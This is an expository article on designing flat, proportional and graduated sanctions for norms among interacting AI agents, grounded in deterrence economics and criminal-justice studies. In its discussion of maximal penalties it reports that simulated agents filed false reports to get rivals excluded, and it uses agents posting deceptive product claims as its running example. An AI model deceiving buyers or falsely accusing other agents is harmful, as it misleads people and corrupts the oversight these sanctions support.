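# Proportional and graduated sanctions among artificial agents

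## What a graduated sanction is, and the case for a maximal one

Software agents increasingly work alongside agents that other people built. For example, marketing agents compete for attention on the same social network, and pricing agents sell in the same market. Such groups need norms, which are rules of conduct that members expect one another to follow, whether a designer wrote them down or the agents learned them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tell simulated marketing agents not to post deceptive product claims. A sanction is a penalty that other agents, or the platform, impose on an agent because they believe it has violated a norm, such as a fine, a lower score or a week's exclusion. If that belief is false, they penalize an agent that complied.

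*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes norms from conventions by the expectation that violations will be sanctioned. If most agents write dates in one format but nobody penalizes those that don't, the format is a convention. Some authors use "sanction" more broadly. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, also count rewards for compliance, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) stresses the effect on onlookers, who learn from a sanction what the group accepts. Deterrence theory needs only the narrow sense of a sanction as a penalty.

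A designer who controls the environment can make a violation impossible instead of punishing it. A simulated fishery, for example, can reject any catch above the quota. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) contrasts this "regimentation" with enforcement, which leaves the violation possible and attaches a consequence to it. Yan and colleagues object that prevention limits the agents' autonomy, and that the central authority that usually runs it becomes impractical in large distributed systems. Regimentation also needs a rule that software can check before the agent acts, which is possible for a quota but hardly for a ban on deceptive claims.

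### The agents and their dilemmas

Research on sanctions uses several kinds of artificial agents. Programmed agents follow rules that a designer wrote. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to increase its expected reward. For example, a pricing program might try many prices and settle on those that earned the most. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several such agents at once.

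*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes what designers usually add to a large language model to make an agent: a profile that fixes the agent's role, a memory, a way of planning, and tools such as web search or code execution. A marketing agent, for example, might read the most popular posts of the previous round and write a new one. A sanction can reach such an agent as text in its prompt. But this text doesn't change the model itself, and unless a memory component stores it, its influence ends with the session.

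Many norms that need enforcement arise in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by defecting but all lose if everyone does. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes a warehouse where robots from different designers borrow tools and must return them, until a new designer, under pressure for results, builds a robot that ignores the rule. The paper models the temptation to break the rule as a two-player prisoner's dilemma. If both agents obey, each gets 2. If only one obeys, it gets −10 and the other gets 10. If neither obeys, each gets −5. An agent therefore gains 8 by defecting against an obedient partner and 5 by defecting against another defector, but both agents do worse when both defect than when both obey.

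A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they put into a common pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If all give everything, each ends with 32. A player who gives nothing while the others give everything ends with 44. A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake, that anyone in the group can draw on and that overuse depletes, so the temptation is to take too much rather than to give too little.

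### Flat, proportional and graduated penalties

A flat sanction has the same size for every violation. A proportional sanction rises with the severity of the single violation. A graduated sanction starts low and rises with each repeated violation by the same agent. Proportionality and graduation are independent of each other, and a scheme can have both. Take a fishing agent that exceeds its quota three times, and compare a flat fine of 20, a proportional fine of 1 per tonne, a graduated fine that starts at 5 and doubles, and a combined fine whose rate per tonne starts at 1 and doubles:

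| Violation | Flat | Proportional | Graduated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: 10 tonnes over | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Second: 10 tonnes over | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Third: 40 tonnes over | 20 | 40 | 20 | 160 |

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds a graduated sanction to the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate a principle that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom proposed for human commons. Each player *i* has a defection counter *k*, and a player who defects serves an extra λ*k* years in jail, where λ sets how steeply the penalty rises. With λ = 2, a defector whose counter stands at three serves six extra years. The sanction doesn't change the partner's payoff.

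Fines and jail terms need translation before they apply to software. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort the possibilities into three classes:

- Reward or score penalties lower the number that the agent is trying to raise, or a trust score on which its future business depends. For a learning agent the penalty can sit inside the training reward itself.
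- Capability sanctions take away something the agent can do, such as a communication channel, shared memory or the right to call certain tools.
- Participation sanctions restrict access to other agents. They run from soft exclusion, in which the agent keeps working but only with few partners or in a probationary pool, through removal for a fixed period, to permanent debarment.

Any of these sanctions can escalate. Idowu and colleagues would let the penalty become larger, more restrictive or longer when violations are repeated, or when the platform is more confident that they occurred. Sanctions can also escalate from one class to another. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes a ladder of this kind for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base: a warning, then a limit on the rate of contributions, then suspension of privileges, then a ban. Violations are also weighted by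 severity, with a low weight for poor content and a high one for coordinated abuse. The ladder is only a design so far, because Johnson's simulation did not test it.

Johnson describes two functions of the ladder. An agent with a memory, or an attentive operator, may change its conduct to avoid the next rung. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions will not, but a rate limit still slows the damage it does. Johnson calls this second function containment. It works whether or not the agent responds to incentives, and the economic theory of deterrence does not include it.

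### The parts of a sanctioning scheme

A graduated scheme must first detect a possible violation, then judge its severity, consult and update the agent's record, set the size of the sanction, carry it out, and eventually let it expire. The main practical attraction of a flat scheme is that it can skip judging severity and using the record, two steps where mistakes can occur.

Yan and colleagues build most of this sequence into software. A detector picks out actions that a norm governs. An evaluator decides whether the action broke the norm and uses the history of earlier sanctions to choose a fitting one, which an executor applies. A controller monitors whether the sanction worked, and a legislator revises the rules based on the results. In their small example, an agent named Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If it misses the deadline and no emergency excuses it, the program creates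 a fine of 20. A further rule multiplies the fine by 10 and gives another agent, Bob, two seconds to apply it. As the enforcer, Bob is also subject to a norm, and the sanction for failing is removal from the system.

Judging severity includes asking whether a failure counts as a violation at all. Johnson distinguishes malfunction from hostility by the pattern of errors. Random failures suggest a software bug, while systematic bias suggests intent. A malfunctioning agent goes into temporary quarantine with less voting weight, but its place on the sanctions ladder does not change.

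The need for old violations to expire is easy to overlook. If a graduated scheme keeps them on record permanently, even a small rate of honest mistakes would eventually bring a long-lived agent the harshest sanction.

### The deterrence condition

How large must a sanction be? Let *g* be what an agent gains from a violation, *p* the probability that the platform catches it, and *s* the sanction. Suppose the agent keeps the gain even when the platform catches it. It then ends up with *g* − *s* with probability *p* and with *g* otherwise, which on average is

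*p*(*g* − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g* = *g* − *ps*.

Compliance yields zero on this scale, so the violation pays only if *g* exceeds *ps*. The sanction deters when

*ps* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *s* ≥ *g*/*p*.

With a gain of *g* = 2 and a detection rate of *p* = 0.25, the sanction must be at least 8, four times the gain. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma, defecting against an obedient partner gains 8, so the sanction must be at least 32 at the same detection rate.

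Severity enters the condition only through *g*, and the agent's record does not enter it at all. The condition gives no reason for a low first penalty. If anything, it counts against one, because a first sanction below *g*/*p* leaves the first violation profitable unless the agent also expects its new record to make it worse off later.

### Becker's argument for rare and heavy fines

The condition fixes only the product of *p* and *s*. A sanction of 200 with detection at 0.01 deters exactly as well as a sanction of 8 with detection at 0.25, but the platform has to check only 10 of every 1,000 actions instead of 250. This is the core argument of *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968 and founded the modern economics of law enforcement.

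Becker treats an offender as someone who compares expected benefits and costs like anyone else, and asks which policy minimises the total loss to society. In simplified form, with *O* for the number of offences, the loss is

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *b p s O*.

*D* is the net damage from offences, *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term is the social cost of the punishments carried out. The factor *b* depends on the kind of punishment. It is above one for prison, because the prisoner suffers and others pay for the guards, and about zero for a fine, because someone else receives what the offender loses. If *p* falls and *s* rises in the same proportion, *ps* stays the same. The number of offences also stays the same if offenders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. The damage and the cost of punishment are then unchanged,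 but the cost of detection falls, so the loss keeps shrinking as *p* approaches zero.

Becker set no ceiling on the fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, credit later work, including their own from 1979, with the stricter conclusion that the optimal fine equals the offender's entire wealth. If the fine were lower, the state could raise it and spend less on detection while keeping *ps* constant, so the lower fine would not be optimal.

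For a software agent, the nearest equivalent is permanent exclusion. Ye and Steinhardt begin their experiments with such a rule, under which any report removes the accused agent and sets all its later rewards to zero. Even this maximum penalty varies with its timing. In a 15-round simulation, an agent removed after round 2 loses 13 rounds of reward, while one removed after round 14 loses one.

The result depends on detection being both costly and adjustable. Polinsky and Shavell show that if the detection rate is fixed, the best fine for risk-neutral offenders is *h*/*p*, where *h* is the harm and *p* is the probability of detection. With certain detection, the best fine is *h*, which is a proportional sanction. A platform that logs every action and can check its rules automatically has close to certain detection, so the maximal penalty saves it very little. When someone has to read a post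 and judge whether it deceives, detection costs money and Becker's argument applies again.

### What the argument assumes

The basic argument for a maximal sanction assumes rational offenders, costless sanctions, no errors, no retaliation and only one kind of violation. Graded schemes are worth considering when these assumptions fail, but some failures weaken the argument much more than others.

The case for a maximal sanction holds for risk-neutral offenders even if courts sometimes convict the innocent. Polinsky and Shavell find that the best fine is still the maximum, because heavier fines come with proportionally fewer convictions. The case can also hold when sanctions are costly to impose, since a few long prison terms can add up to the same total as many short ones. It weakens when people are risk-averse, because a small chance of ruin is then a burden in itself, and errors place that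 burden on those who comply as well. Polinsky and Shavell count the burden as a social cost and conclude that the best fine is generally below the maximum. Becker had drawn the opposite conclusion for risk-averse offenders, on the ground that rare, heavy penalties deter them especially well, but his basic loss formula has no term for the burden of risk. An agent trained to maximise expected reward is risk-neutral in that reward by construction, but the firm that depends on the agent may well be risk-averse.

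Rationality is the more doubtful assumption for software. The threat in Brafman and Tennenholtz works because the designers of other agents know about it in advance, and if it is well designed, nobody ever has to carry it out. Brafman and Tennenholtz need a different method for reinforcement learners. A learner that knows nothing of the rules beyond its own rewards meets a one-in-a-hundred penalty, on average, once in a hundred violations, and until then its experience is that violations increase its rewards. Even for humans, the evidence Becker cites suggests that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model that makes them risk-seeking, and the best policy for risk-seeking offenders generally avoids a near-zero probability of detection.

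The size of a penalty can also change how others behave. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high, so that *p* falls as *s* rises. If one report can remove a rival for good, competing agents have a reason to file false ones, and Ye and Steinhardt observed agents doing so. Agents that punish their peers can also face retaliation, unlike the state that enforces penalties in Becker's model.

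The assumption that there is only one kind of violation is false in almost every setting. A marketing agent, for example, can exaggerate a product's battery life or invent endorsements from nonexistent users. If both are punished with permanent exclusion and the platform is equally likely to notice either, an agent that has decided to break the rules has no reason to stop at exaggeration.

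## Matching the penalty to the severity of the violation

Permanent exclusion for every violation gives an agent that will violate anyway no incentive to choose the less harmful violation. This incentive is called marginal deterrence. Long before Becker's economics, Beccaria observed in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that if two crimes do unequal damage but carry equal punishments, nothing deters people from the greater crime when it brings more advantage.

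Jeremy Bentham set out rules for matching punishments to offences in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He argued that a legislator should first try to prevent all offences. If someone is going to offend regardless, the legislator should try to make them choose the less harmful of the offences that would serve their purpose, so the punishment for the greater offence must be high enough to make them prefer the lesser. Bentham applied the same logic within a single offence, where each additional part of the harm should carry its own motive against it. A fine per tonne of excess catch does this, whereas a flat fine gives no motive to stop after the first excess tonne.

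Bentham also warned against too fine a scale of penalties. People do not keep many small distinctions in mind, and a schedule that confuses them loses its effect. This limit comes from human memory, so it does not constrain a programmed agent that can look up a fine in a table of any length. A reinforcement learner, however, has to incur a penalty before it can adjust to it, so a schedule with many steps takes longer to learn.

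George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970; reprinted as Stigler, 1974) uses marginal deterrence to argue against Becker's conclusion. Stigler points out that a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. He therefore requires expected penalties to rise with expected gains, so that a larger offence never brings a larger net profit.

### Two violations and a cap on the sanction

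Suppose an agent can commit a small violation with gain *g*₁ or a large one with gain *g*₂, and the platform detects both with the same probability *p*. The sanctions are *s*₁ and *s*₂. On average the small violation is worth *g*₁ − *ps*₁ and the large one *g*₂ − *ps*₂, so the agent prefers the small one if

*p*(*s*₂ − *s*₁) > *g*₂ − *g*₁.

Only the difference between the two sanctions affects which violation is more attractive. If the platform raises both sanctions by the same amount, both violations become less attractive, but their ranking stays the same.

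Suppose the detection rate is 0.25, and an agent gains 2 from a small violation and 5 from a large one. Suppose also that the platform can impose a sanction of at most 16, perhaps because permanent exclusion would reduce the agent's future reward by 16. Deterring the large violation would take a sanction of 5/0.25 = 20, which is more than the platform can impose.

| Sanctions (small, large) | Value of small violation | Value of large violation | Agent with both options | Agent with only the small option |
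|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | −2 | +1 | Commits the large one | Complies |
| 8 and 16 | 0 | +1 | Commits the large one | Complies |
| 3 and 16 | +1.25 | +1 | Commits the small one | Commits the small one |

Under the flat sanction of 16, the agent loses 2 on average from the small violation but earns 1 from the large one, so it commits the large one. With sanctions of 3 for the small violation and 16 for the large one, the expected penalties differ by 3.25. The gains differ by only 3, so the agent switches to the small violation.

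The last column shows the drawback of lowering the sanction for the small violation. The flat sanction kept agents that could commit only the small violation compliant, but with a sanction of 3 the violation earns them 1.25 and they start to commit it. No intermediate sanction avoids this, because the agent with both options switches to the small violation only if it is worth more than the large one, which is worth 1. That requires a sanction below 4 for the small violation, while deterring an agent that has only the small option takes at least 8.

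Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the harms and on the number of agents of each kind. Suppose a small violation does harm of 1 and a large one harm of 10. If 10 agents have both options and 50 have only the small one, the flat sanction results in 10 large violations, for a total harm of 100, and the graded sanctions result in 60 small violations, for a total harm of 60. If 200 agents have only the small option, the total harm is 210 under the graded sanctions and still 100 under the flat one, so the flat sanction is better. If *n* agents have both options and *m* have only the small one, grading reduces total harm when the ratio of the large harm to the small one exceeds 1 + *m*/*n*.

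The problem arises only because the platform can't deter the large violation. If detection rose from 0.25 to 0.32, a flat sanction of 16 would make both violations unprofitable, and there would be no need to steer agents towards the small one. In practice, some agents gain more than others, and a few may gain too much for any feasible sanction to deter them. Stigler notes that doubling or halving an otherwise suitable schedule of sanctions distorts the choice between offences. If the platform halved the sanctions in the example to 1.5 and 8, the large violation would be worth 3 and the small one about 1.6, so the agent would go back to the large one.

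The argument from marginal deterrence applies to any agent that picks the option with the highest expected return, including a reinforcement learner that has tried both violations often enough to know the return from each. It doesn't depend on human psychology. Garvie and Keeler (1994), in an analysis of how regulators enforce pollution rules, list marginal deterrence as a reason why the maximum fine may not be the best. They also list risk aversion, which an offender may or may not have.

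### Varying detection instead of the sanction

The example assumes that the platform detects both violations at the same rate. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (Shavell, 1989) shows that the best sanctions depend on this assumption. If general enforcement effort sets the same probability of detection for all acts, the best sanctions may rise more steeply with harm than if each offender had only one act to consider. If the state can choose its effort separately for each act, the best sanctions are the same for every act.

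The explanation for the second result is close to Becker's argument. The expected sanction, *ps*, is what deters, and the state can grade it through *p* as well as through *s*. Keeping every sanction at its maximum and checking less for minor acts achieves the same gradation with less detection work. In the example, a platform that detects 13% of small violations and 32% of large ones can use the flat sanction of 16 for both. The expected sanctions are then 2.08 and 5.12, each slightly above the gain, so both kinds of agent comply. No pair of sanctions could achieve this at a uniform detection rate of 25%.

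For artificial agents, the choice between flat and proportional sanctions therefore depends on how violations are detected. A moderator who reads a random sample of posts in full is about as likely to notice an exaggeration as an invented endorsement. This is general enforcement, which favours proportional sanctions. A platform with a separate test for each violation can instead keep the sanction flat and test more often for the more serious violation. For example, it could match endorsements to real accounts more often than it compares claims with a product's data sheet. Stigler saw something similar in ordinary policing, where the state more tenaciously pursues people who commit larger crimes.

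### Harm or gain as the measure of severity

A proportional sanction needs a measure of severity. The two obvious candidates are the harm to others and the gain to the violator. Beccaria wanted the obstacles to a crime to grow with both. But harm and gain can differ widely, and they lead to different sanctions.

Polinsky and Shavell's fine of *h*/*p* is based on the harm *h* and works like a price, because the agent goes ahead only if its gain exceeds the harm. A sanction based on gain is meant to stop the violation however valuable it is to the violator. Bentham's first rule takes this second approach, since it requires the punishment to outweigh the profit of the offence. For Bentham, the mischief of an offence determines how much punishment is worth using to prevent it.

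Suppose agents share a server with a limit on requests, and a burst above the limit delays the others, causing a harm of 5. One agent would gain 2 from a burst that refreshes its price list. Another would gain 50 from a burst that restores its owner's data after a failure. With a detection rate of 0.25, the harm-based sanction is 20, so a violator loses 5 on average. The first agent complies, and the second exceeds the limit, which leaves the group better off by 45. A sanction of at least 200, based on the second agent's gain, would have prevented this useful violation.

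Becker limited punishment partly by the social value of what offenders gain. Stigler objected to counting such gains at all, asking what evidence there is that society places any positive value on the utility someone derives from murder or arson. His objection is strong for deceptive product claims, where the marketing agent gains at the expense of misled buyers, but weak when an agent exceeds a request limit to restore data, because the restored data are a real benefit. A single penalty scale for all norms would therefore get one of these cases wrong.

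The platform can often estimate harm from its own records, such as the delay that a burst caused, but the gain is known mainly to the firm that runs the agent, which has an incentive to understate it. Bentham pointed out that if a punishment is smaller than the profit from an offence, the offence occurs anyway and the punishment is "thrown away". A harm-based sanction doesn't require the platform to know the gain, but it steers an agent from the large violation to the small one only if the extra harm exceeds the extra gain. Even then, it may fail to do so if it reaches its cap before it reflects the full harm.

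### Overdeterrence near an unclear boundary

Agents often don't know exactly what counts as a violation, though the examples so far have assumed they do. If a marketing agent writes that a battery "lasts all day", some judges might call the claim deceptive and others might not. Suppose the phrase is permitted and worth 0.5 to the agent, but there is a 5% chance that the platform will mistake it for deception. With a sanction of 16, the expected penalty is 0.8, so the agent drops the phrase. With a sanction of 3, the expected penalty is 0.15, so the agent posts it. Overdeterrence is the loss that results when agents avoid useful, permitted actions, like posting this phrase, for fear of penalties.

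Measurement error has the same effect as vague wording. Suppose, for example, that a fishing agent has a quota of 100 tonnes. The platform weighs every catch, but its scale can be off by up to 10 tonnes in either direction, with all errors equally likely. Each tonne is worth 1 to the agent.

Under a flat fine of 100 for any reading above the 100-tonne quota, each tonne that the agent leaves in the lake lowers the chance of a fine by one twentieth. This saves it 5 in expected fines and loses it 1 in fish, so the agent cuts its catch to 90 tonnes, where even the largest error can't produce a reading above 100, and gives up 10 tonnes of permitted fishing. If the fine is instead 2 for each tonne by which the reading exceeds the quota, an agent that catches exactly 100 tonnes still gets a high reading half the time and pays 5 on average. But catching one tonne less would save it slightly under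 1 in fines and lose it 1 in fish, while catching one tonne more would gain it 1 in fish and add slightly over 1 in fines, so it catches its full quota and no more. The proportional fine still penalises an agent that complied, which is a separate problem, but it doesn't lead the agent to fish below its quota.

The risk of misjudgement is a better argument for proportional sanctions than marginal deterrence, at least where the boundary is unclear. Observers mostly confuse permitted acts with mild violations and seldom with grave ones, so low sanctions for mild violations reduce the penalty that agents are most likely to receive by mistake. The argument also works when every agent can be deterred. It doesn't depend on psychology, since the fishing agent in the example is risk-neutral and only adds up its expected losses. A risk-averse agent would stay even further below the quota.

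Overdeterrence is hard to see in an enforcer's statistics. Stigler complained that enforcement agencies do not fully account for the costs they impose on the people they regulate, and that the figures they report cannot show whether they enforce too much. In fiscal 1966, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants for truthful labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases. A platform that judges its moderators by the violations they find has the same problem, because its logs do not record permitted posts that agents decided not to write.

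### Certainty and severity among human offenders

In the deterrence condition, doubling the probability of detection has the same effect as doubling the sanction. Bentham thought people could do this sort of arithmetic, writing that some calculate less exactly than others, "but all men calculate." Criminal justice research gives some idea of how well the condition describes people.

In *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, Roodman (2017) reviewed about three dozen studies for Open Philanthropy, a funder that was supporting criminal justice reform at the time. He obtained or reconstructed the data for eight of them, found significant methodological problems in seven and changed the interpretation of four. He concluded that tougher sentences hardly deter crime at current American levels.

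Roodman describes research on drunk-driving laws in Britain and Finland. In October 1967 a British law made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on the roads fell noticeably, especially on weekend nights, but most of the gain faded within a few years. The researcher H. Laurence Ross suspected that the publicity had led drivers to overestimate their chance of being caught. In 1970 the police carried out only one breath test for every two million vehicle miles, and drivers gradually found out how low the risk was. Finland instead made its penalties more severe. It doubled the maximum sentence for drunk driving to four years in 1950 and raised it to eight years for fatal accidents in 1957, with no obvious drop in accidents or deaths.

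Other studies support the same conclusion. In Florida, sentences rise sharply when an offender turns 18, but a study of 64,073 young people with an earlier arrest found no statistically significant drop in new serious offences at that birthday. In New Jersey, researchers randomly assigned 198 probationers who owed court-ordered payments to different groups. Among those who received a notice that credibly threatened jail, 39% eventually paid in full, compared with 13% under ordinary supervision. The New Jersey authorities could see at once who had not paid.

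An Italian study is the main exception in this group. In August 2006, Italy released about 22,000 prisoners early, on condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would also serve the suspended part of the old sentence. Each additional month of suspended sentence lowered the chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of about 11.5%. That would be a strong response to severity, but the people with more time suspended had also spent less time in prison, and Roodman could not fully separate the two effects. His best guess is that deterrence explains much of the result, perhaps because the threat was so personal.

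Neither the fading of the British effect nor a weak response to severity requires human psychology. Any agent that learns the detection rate from experience will correct an initial overestimate. Reinforcement learners also usually discount the future, which means that they give later rewards less weight. Suppose an agent earns 1 per round and weights each round at 0.9 of the one before. It then loses about 6.5 if excluded for ten rounds and 10 if excluded permanently. Permanent exclusion is therefore only about one and a half times as severe, whereas doubling the detection rate always doubles the expected sanction. Ross's second explanation for the failure of severe penalties, that police and judges resist applying sentences they consider excessive, does depend on people and doesn't apply if software imposes the sanction automatically.

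### The three-strikes law in California

California's three-strikes law of 1994 looks like a natural test of marginal deterrence. A strike is a conviction for a serious or violent felony. With one strike on record, the sentence for any later felony doubled. With two, it became three times the normal sentence or 25 years to life, whichever was longer. The law raised the penalty with the offender's record, but it also made the penalty depend less on the severity of the new crime, since many minor felonies carried the same 25 years to life as a robbery for someone with two strikes.

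Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared people convicted twice of strikeable offences with people tried twice for such offences but convicted of a lesser offence on one of those occasions. They argued that the two groups should otherwise be alike because the outcome of a trial depends largely on chance, such as the quality of a witness or a lawyer. Among prisoners released in 1994, those with two strikes had about 15% fewer arrests per year. Their expected sentence for another felony had roughly quadrupled, from 64 months to 22 years, so each 10% increase in the sentence reduced crime by only 1.2%.

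Even this modest effect is uncertain. Roodman reanalysed the data and found that the two-strike group had fewer earlier arrests, an average of 7.57 compared with 8.53 in the comparison group. He also found that the difference in later arrests was largely confined to drug offences, for which arrests were 31% lower. For the major violent and property crimes that the FBI tracks, the estimate was 0.3% lower, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the margin of error was wide.

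*I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008), named after an old proverb about marginal deterrence, examines the shift between types of crime. In its model, people differ in how burdensome they find crime, and each chooses between no crime, non-violent crime and violent crime. If the penalty for non-violent crime is raised to the level for violent crime, fewer people commit any crime, but a larger share of those who still do choose violence. The worked example above shows the same two effects.

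Iyengar tested the model on people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. She compared offenders who had the same earlier convictions in a different order, because she understood the order to determine how many strikes they had. A burglary followed by a theft would count as two strikes, but the reverse order as only one. After the law took effect, the probability of reoffending within two years fell by 28% among people facing a third strike. Among those who reoffended, the probability that the crime was violent rose by about 9 percentage points.

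Roodman found that the research design behind these numbers, which would otherwise fit the theory well, appears to rest on a misreading of the law. Only serious or violent felonies count as strikes, regardless of the order of the offenses. Someone who commits burglary and then theft has one strike and faces the same sentence as someone who commits them in the reverse order, so a difference between the two people can't show the effect of the law.

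Iyengar also cautioned that non-violent offenders may have been easier to deter, in which case violence would make up a larger share of the remaining crime even if nobody had switched to it. She thought that at least some offenders did switch, because robbery rose while burglary fell, and the two crimes have similar aims but differ in the use of force. She estimated that the law prevented 74,000 violent crimes a year by reducing participation in crime and added 21,000 through the shift to more serious crime, so violent crime still fell overall.

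The evidence on murder is contradictory. Iyengar cites a comparison of states by Marvell and Moody (2000), who found that three-strikes laws had little effect on overall crime but were followed by a significant increase in murders. In her own data murders decreased, which she attributed to the death penalty because it still gave murderers more to lose than robbers. California therefore provides no reliable measurement of marginal deterrence. The theory follows from the arithmetic of expected returns, but it is unknown how many offenders can choose between two violations and compare the penalties.

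Iyengar also reported that some offenders left California. Among those who committed new crimes, the share doing so outside the state rose by 8.5 percentage points for people facing a third strike. The problem with her comparison groups affects this estimate too. But harsher penalties clearly give offenders a reason to move somewhere more lenient, and this incentive should be stronger for software, because a firm can move an agent to another platform far more easily than a person can move to another state.

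### Small and certain penalties: HOPE probation

Hawaii's HOPE programme (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement) was designed to put certainty of punishment ahead of severity. Probation is supervised release under conditions, typically including drug tests. Before the programme, probationers in Hawaii often missed or failed as many as ten tests before a judge heard about them, and could then be imprisoned for a long time. Judge Steven Alm replaced this with random testing and an immediate short stay in jail for every violation. Most hearings took place within 72 hours, and afterwards the person returned to probation.

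Roodman describes a randomised trial with 493 people. After a year, the probationers assigned to HOPE had failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% under ordinary probation. They had also spent an average of 138 days in jail or prison, compared with 267, although HOPE sent people there more readily. The US Department of Justice then funded trials of similar programmes elsewhere. The largest covered 1,504 people in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, and another took place in Delaware.

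| Trial | People | Follow-up | New arrest, HOPE | New arrest, ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 493 | 12 months | 21% | 47% |
| Hawaii | 493 | 76 months | 42% | 47% |
| Four mainland sites | 1,504 | 650 days | 40% | 44% |
| Delaware | 384 | 18 months | 53% | 56% |

The mainland trials did not reproduce the large gains. In the four-site trial, 28% of the HOPE group received a new conviction, compared with 26% of the others, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018). However, 30% of HOPE probationers missed at least one appointment with their officers, compared with 44% of the others. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programmes, classifies the replication as ineffective, but notes that a small subsample had fewer positive drug tests after a year. Roodman,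 who is slightly more favourable, calculates an average of 0.70 arrests per person under HOPE and 0.83 under ordinary probation, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Poor execution does not obviously explain the results. The evaluators checked eleven elements of the programme, such as the certainty of sanctions and the time to a hearing, and each site met a 60% standard on at least nine. Roodman found no consensus among the researchers about what went wrong. Mark Kleiman, who had helped evaluate the Hawaiian programme, blamed a rigid design that ignored local conditions. Alm blamed departures from his model, and added that HOPE had always relied on treatment and positive incentives as well as sanctions.

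The trials provide limited evidence on whether small or heavy penalties work better, because none varied the size of the sanction while holding the rest constant. HOPE changed the frequency of testing, the speed of the response and the size of the sanction all at once. It also lengthened the jail stay with each further violation, for example from three days to five. On the mainland, frequent small penalties did about as well as the usual practice of rare and sometimes heavy ones, so those results don't favor either approach.

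Roodman argues that the results are weak because poverty, addiction or mental illness leaves most people who commit crimes with few other options, so they respond little to sanctions of any kind. By contrast, a marketing agent that gives up a false claim can post a true one in the same round, so it may respond to a small, certain sanction more readily than a person with an addiction does.

At the four sites, HOPE probationers had more recorded violations than the comparison group (3,770 compared with 3,134), and the National Institute of Justice notes that closer monitoring may account for the difference. That explanation doesn't depend on psychology, so a platform that improves its detection should also expect its count of violations to rise at first, even if its agents are behaving better.

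## Raising the penalty with each repetition

HOPE lengthened the jail stay with each further violation, and most penalty systems also punish repeat offences more heavily. In the United States, a repeat offence can double the penalty under the Clean Water Act, quadruple it under Virginia's pesticide law and multiply it by up to ten under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, according to *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (Dana, 2001). Most people regard such increases as common sense, but economists have found them hard to justify. In 2018 the economist Avinash Dixit still described the modelling of graduated punishments as an unresolved research problem, according to *Explaining escalating prices and fines* (Buehler and Eschenbaum, 2020).

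The harm-based fine of *h*/*p* gives no reason to raise the penalty for a repeat offence if the harm and the detection rate stay the same. Dana gives the example of a company that illegally discharges waste into the ocean, which does as much harm the first time as the tenth. An offender who pays the fine and offends again presumably gains more than the harm, and on this view should go ahead. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, compares such offences to repeat purchases of a product. If the aim is instead to prevent the violation altogether, a high enough penalty will do so on the first occasion, and a higher second penalty would achieve nothing more.

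### Why some models favour falling penalties

In several models, the best penalty for a second offence is lower than for the first. Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, considers agents who may offend twice and have limited wealth, so a higher first fine leaves less money for a second fine. The best scheme in this model takes their entire wealth for the first offence and nothing for the second.

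Suppose an agent has 16 to lose in total and the detection rate is 0.25. The platform can divide the 16 between a first and a second conviction in different ways:

| First conviction | Second conviction | Largest gain per violation that the fines deter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0 | 3.2 |

With the rising fines, a first violation costs the agent only 1 on average, so any agent that gains more than 1 commits it. With the falling fines, a first violation costs 4 on average, but a conviction makes the next violation free. An agent that gains *g* per violation can violate once, and then again if the platform catches it. Its average gain from doing so is *g* − 4 + 0.25*g*, which is negative when *g* is below 3.2. The first fine deters more because every agent faces it from the start, whereas the second applies only after a conviction. Agents that the first fine deters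 never get the free violation, because they are never convicted.

Miceli's survey credits Burnovski and Safra (1994) with a similar result, and Motchenkova (2014), in *Cost minimizing sequential punishment policies for repeat offenders*, derives falling penalties for identical offenders with limited wealth. A government that profits from fines may still want to fine the second offence. Emons (2004), in *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, finds that such a government will keep to the falling scheme if the benefit and harm of the offence are not too large, and that equal fines are best otherwise. Permanent exclusion avoids this problem because it takes everything at the first conviction, and an excluded agent cannot commit a second violation.

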